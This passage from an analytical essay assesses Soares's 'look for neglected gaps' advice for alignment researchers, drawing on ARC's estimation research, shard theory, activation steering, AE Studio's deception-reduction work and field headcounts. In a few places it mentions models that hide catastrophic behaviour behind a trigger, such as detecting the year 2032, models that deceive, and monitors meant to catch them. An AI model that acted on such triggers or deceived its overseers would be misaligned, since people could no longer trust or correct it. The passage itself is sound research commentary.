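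A newcomer acting on shock rarely knows how many people have considered the project and rejected it, and Soares encourages newcomers to trust their own impression. If the project could hurt others, the newcomer is close to the naive person in the original model. Asking around is easier than working out what other people's silence means, and it lets them explain their reasons.

### When no gap stands out

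Some readers will look for a gap and find none. Soares recommends that they do other things they find exciting. He thinks people who can be enthusiastic about other ways of improving the world will find it easier to work against existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) if an opportunity comes. Someone who has suppressed their enthusiasm may not regain it when the opportunity comes.

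He offers no evidence for this view of motivation, but it fits his idea that good work comes from plans a person believes in. He also quotes a guide that tells alignment researchers to ask what their own questions are, instead of what the field's open questions are. One commenter said that basically everything useful they had done came from working this way, and that they tended to stagnate when they thought about alignment as other people saw it.

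A LessWrong commenter thought that Soares undermined the advice by admitting that he saw no way to help much himself. The commenter argued that if Soares considers the problem intractable, he is telling people to stop worrying and leave it to experts who also think it is too hard. And if everyone has deliberately dropped the ball because the problem seems intractable, that is the kind of neglect he tells people to look for. The complaint is partly unfair, because Soares wants people to pursue neglected paths even when he disagrees, and he excuses only those who see nothing to try. But a newcomer who treats his pessimism as an expert verdict may give up before noticing anything to try.

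Another commenter had assumed that everyone in alignment was already looking for better ideas, whatever they were working on. The co-founder of AI Safety Support replied that people don't do this by default, and that she had needed someone to prompt her. If she is right, some newcomers who see no gap may never have felt entitled to look for one.

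## How people who chose work this way have fared

In February 2023, Soares cited Christiano's research and shard theory as examples of the right attitude, and both have now had almost four years to produce results. Those results are evidence about his advice only if shock led people to the work. People also take up neglected work for other reasons, such as calculating that one more person would make a large difference.

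### Christiano's research since 2023

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) may have had its largest effect so far through a side project, the evaluation group METR, which tests what AI models can do. METR began inside ARC under the name ARC Evals, according to METR's profile *Paul Christiano*.

The research that Soares had in mind has become more mathematical. ARC wants to predict how a neural network will behave by analysing its internal workings, instead of running it on many inputs and counting what happens. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, testing a million inputs will almost certainly miss it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

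Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, took on a simple version of the problem, which is to find a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and average the results. They start instead from a statistical summary of the inputs (the averages, how the values vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve) and calculate how each layer changes it. For a network n units wide and a typical error of ε, the work grows in proportion to

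n²/ε² for sampling, and n/ε² for their best method,

provided the error is small enough. On networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, their methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

These networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes what a trained network would require. The estimate starts by treating the network as random, then changes as someone supplies arguments that explain its structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet know how to find such arguments. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The part of the plan that would catch a model producing good-looking results for the wrong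 reasons is mostly on hold, and he can't say how it would work.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. This attitude is very close to what Soares means by believing in a plan.

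Christiano's reasons for choosing this work are less like Soares's heuristic. He feels that the safety community undervalues this kind of work, but he argues for it by comparing it with his other options and estimating that ARC could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. This resembles the weighing of pros and cons that Soares distrusts. Soares was guessing when he described Christiano's state of mind in 2023, so the case is better evidence for working on something neglected than for acting on shock.

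It is also too early to call the work a success. Christiano sees only a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that people could push those methods much harder. A commenter doubted that there was much to push, since most of what developers call alignment looked to him like ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the commenter is right, ARC is trying to fill a bigger gap than Christiano says.

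### Shard theory and activation steering

Turner's motive was much closer to what Soares describes. In early 2022, he and Pope noticed what he calls "glaring problems" in the classical arguments about alignment, and they developed shard theory in response. One reader of Soares's post thought that pursuing a real insight feels less like putting out a fire than like going to school in a clown suit. Turner replied that part of him had felt that way about shard theory at first, but that he later became defiant and irritated.

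By the time Turner recalled his 5% estimate, he had ruled out a quick solution to alignment, though he no longer doubted that the theory had some merit. In October 2024 he still thought it was broadly correct, but wrote that he and Pope never got far into its most interesting parts because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions. He also wished he had stated his claims more precisely.

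At the end of 2022, Turner moved to experiments. He was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that the way to win people over was to do something they didn't know how to do and explain it afterwards. His team looked for shards in a network trained to find cheese in a maze. When Turner subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with the cheese, the agent ignored the cheese. After trying this on only a few mazes, he wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

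Turner, Thiergart and colleagues then applied the method to language models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They recorded a model's internal activity on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the two recordings. Adding that difference to the model's activity as it wrote made its text more positive, with no further training. Dozens of papers followed, and researchers were still studying the method in June 2026 (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*). But Turner and a colleague at Google DeepMind failed to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini model with it.

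By Turner's account, activation steering grew out of shard theory. He has said he would not have tried the maze project without the theory, though he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved. MATS's *Team Shard*, a description of the research group he helps to lead in a training programme for newcomers, also credits the theory with helping to produce the technique. But other people were already close to it. Subramani and colleagues had introduced the term "steering vector" in 2022, so others might soon have developed the technique without Turner.

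Gradient routing has a weaker link to the theory, because it doesn't depend on AI systems having shards. Alex Cloud and colleagues, working in the group Turner had brought together, described it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The method controls which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. In one experiment, they trained a language model so that what it learned from the word "California" went through a single number in its internal state. That number also came to affect related words, which the researchers had not routed. They compare this with steering, which needs a long list of numbers for each concept.

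Soares expected shard theory not to work as a route to alignment, and so far he has been right. His advice still looks fairly good, because the attitude he admired led within a year to a model-steering technique that many others adopted. But this happened only after Turner had given up on a quick solution, and steering a present-day model falls far short of making a superhuman one safe. MATS still lists a formal version of shard theory as a topic for newcomers.

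### Readers' own projects

Several readers of Soares's post said they already worked this way. Elizabeth, a LessWrong writer, said shock was a big reason for her project on vegan nutrition. She couldn't believe that people were urging others to change their diets drastically without any concern for nutrition, when the remedies cost almost nothing and raised no moral problem. Her motive fits Soares's advice, but she didn't say in her comment whether anybody's health improved.

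Another commenter recognised the shock that had led them, with various collaborators, to build many resources for people working on alignment. They worried that this work was keeping them from their own research proposal, which was unlikely to succeed but would help much more directly if it did. The resources were obviously useful and produced quick results. This is awkward for Soares, because shock led this person towards the modest, incremental help he distrusts and away from the long shot.

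A third reader was shocked at how little effort goes into human genetic enhancement, and had spent almost a year on a guide to choosing embryos during IVF. Someone else replied that they had researched ways to enhance adults' intelligence, but had switched to machine learning about seven years earlier, when they came to expect that advanced AI would arrive before they could have a prototype ready. Both had noticed the same gap, but they disagreed about how much time was left. The guide's author accepted that the work was a gamble on biological brains mattering for at least another thirty years.

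These stories have the same weakness as Kiely's, because readers who acted on a similar feeling and wasted a year had less reason to comment.

### Searching for neglect on purpose

In December 2023, AE Studio, a software company, announced its "Neglected Approaches" agenda, which made neglect an explicit criterion for choosing alignment work. Its staff look for good alignment ideas that others have overlooked, build prototypes, and offer engineering help to theorists who need it. They prefer ideas with a "negative alignment tax", which make a system both safer and more capable and so would give developers a commercial reason to adopt them.

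Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on the agenda and lists three outputs. The best known is self-other overlap, a method of training a model to represent itself and other people in similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive them less. In 2025 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues followed it with a paper on reducing deception in language models at larger scale. The other outputs are two studies, one of the mathematics of how language models process text and the other of the conditions under which they report subjective experience.

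AE Studio searches deliberately for overlooked ideas rather than waiting to feel shocked that others have missed them. This has a practical advantage over Soares's heuristic: a company can keep searching after an idea fails, whereas a person who has followed one strong hunch may not soon have another. But AE Studio both funds and carries out the work, and a short list of papers is little evidence of whether the ideas will matter for much more capable systems.

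Since writing the post, Soares has turned to public argument, most prominently in his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. The book doesn't count as a result of the heuristic, because MIRI changed course out of pessimism about alignment research, even though public ignorance of the danger could easily be described as a ball everyone was dropping.

### Joining an agenda or starting from the bottleneck

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that one way he chooses projects is to find an existing agenda that looks promising but has too few people carrying it out, then do the work quickly and well. He thinks this can sometimes double the amount of good work on an agenda. Like Soares, Perez wants people to look for neglected work, but he doesn't mind if the idea came from someone else.

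In a later comment, Perez said this approach is wrong for anyone who, like Soares, finds the existing agendas unpromising or thinks they already get more attention than they deserve. He suspected that the underlying disagreement was about whether alignment is shorter of ideas or of people to carry them out. If ideas are scarcer, another competent person on an existing project adds little, but if people are scarcer, a newcomer who waits to feel shocked is wasting time. Perez also likes to start from the problem and reason backwards, and has done some of his own work that way.

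John Wentworth argues for reasoning backwards much more forcefully in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He accuses most of the field of streetlighting, or working on what is easy to make progress on instead of what matters most. The name comes from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

Wentworth thinks this happens partly by selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and gets some results, so he continues and his funders keep funding him. Across a whole field, this leaves most of the remaining researchers working on easy problems, whether or not anyone intended it. Wentworth also describes a psychological cause. A third researcher, Carol, reaches the hard part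 of ELK, sees no way to begin, and turns away within seconds. She then finds a reason why the easier problem is worth doing.

Like Soares, Wentworth believes that most research misses the core of the problem, and that useful work comes from people who can see a way to approach it. He thinks they need roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and would recruit such people into a community mostly separate from the current field. Soares, by contrast, asks only for some sense that you could do the job or learn to.

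Wentworth's argument exposes a weakness in the heuristic. A person may feel that they could obviously solve a problem because it's easy, and their shock at its neglect then leads them to work on it instead of a harder problem that matters more. The commenter who built resources because they were plainly useful and gave quick feedback is a possible example. Turner might be another, since he left a difficult theory for experiments that brought results and recognition, though he could reply that the experiments taught him more.

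But Wentworth assumes that the field is streetlighting and links to other posts for the evidence. He also says that people who turn away from a hard problem will always find some justification, which makes it difficult for them to show him that their easier work is useful. Starting from the bottleneck also requires agreement on what the bottleneck is. Wentworth's example of a hard problem worth facing is ELK, which Soares had listed in 2022 among the approaches that miss the hard part.

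### Where few people are working

Arb Research estimates that, of the people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, more than 500 were adjusting models by training them on better outputs, 100 to 200 were trying to reverse-engineer what happens inside networks, and over 100 were building filters and monitors to block harmful behaviour. Defences against poisoned training data and the study of strange behaviour in language models had only 5 to 20 people each. Another 20 to 40 worked on extracting information that a model contains but doesn't output, the problem behind ELK.

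One of the smallest groups, of one to ten people, studied whether stories about dangerous AI end up in training data and make later systems behave dangerously. Turner was in this group, so he was again working on a problem that very few others had taken up.

For someone following Perez's method, these figures are a reasonable place to start. One more person would add about 7% to AE Studio's 15 people, but less than 0.2% to the largest group. The figures are less useful to someone following Soares, because a small number may reflect a hidden obstacle or a question that needs only a few people. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. They admit that they mostly miss early work that nobody has written up clearly, and the survey wouldn't include a gap that no one has noticed.

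### What a fair test would need

The moderator who had asked about survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by its successes, also asked which motives tend to produce the largest effects. A commenter replied that spot checks would still be worthwhile. If large achievements often began with someone asking why nobody was doing something, the commenter thought that would be good to know, even if it didn't measure how much an average person would achieve by following that feeling.

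The reply is right only if the spot checks include failures. Suppose people start 1,000 projects, 800 out of shock and 200 after weighing the options, and 1% of each kind succeed. Someone who interviews the ten successful founders will find that eight of them were shocked, although shock made no difference. To learn whether shock helped, they would also need to know how many of the 990 founders who failed were shocked.

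A better test would record people's motives when they start. Turner's feelings about shard theory changed as he worked on it, and successful founders may remember having more conviction than they did. Researchers can't randomly assign who feels shocked, but a training programme could randomly advise half its newcomers to follow Soares's heuristic and the other half to choose from a ranked list of projects. It would need to track everyone, including those who gave up or did harm, and have the results judged by people who didn't know who got which advice.

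Large successes are rare, so the heuristic's effect on them is hard to measure. If it doubled the success rate from 1% to 2%, the programme would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is several times the number of people in most of the areas that Arb Research surveyed.

It would be much easier to test the more modest part of Soares's claim, that people who believe in a plan either succeed or learn something concrete. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other did either within a year, about 95 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, provided they wrote down beforehand what would count as a lesson.
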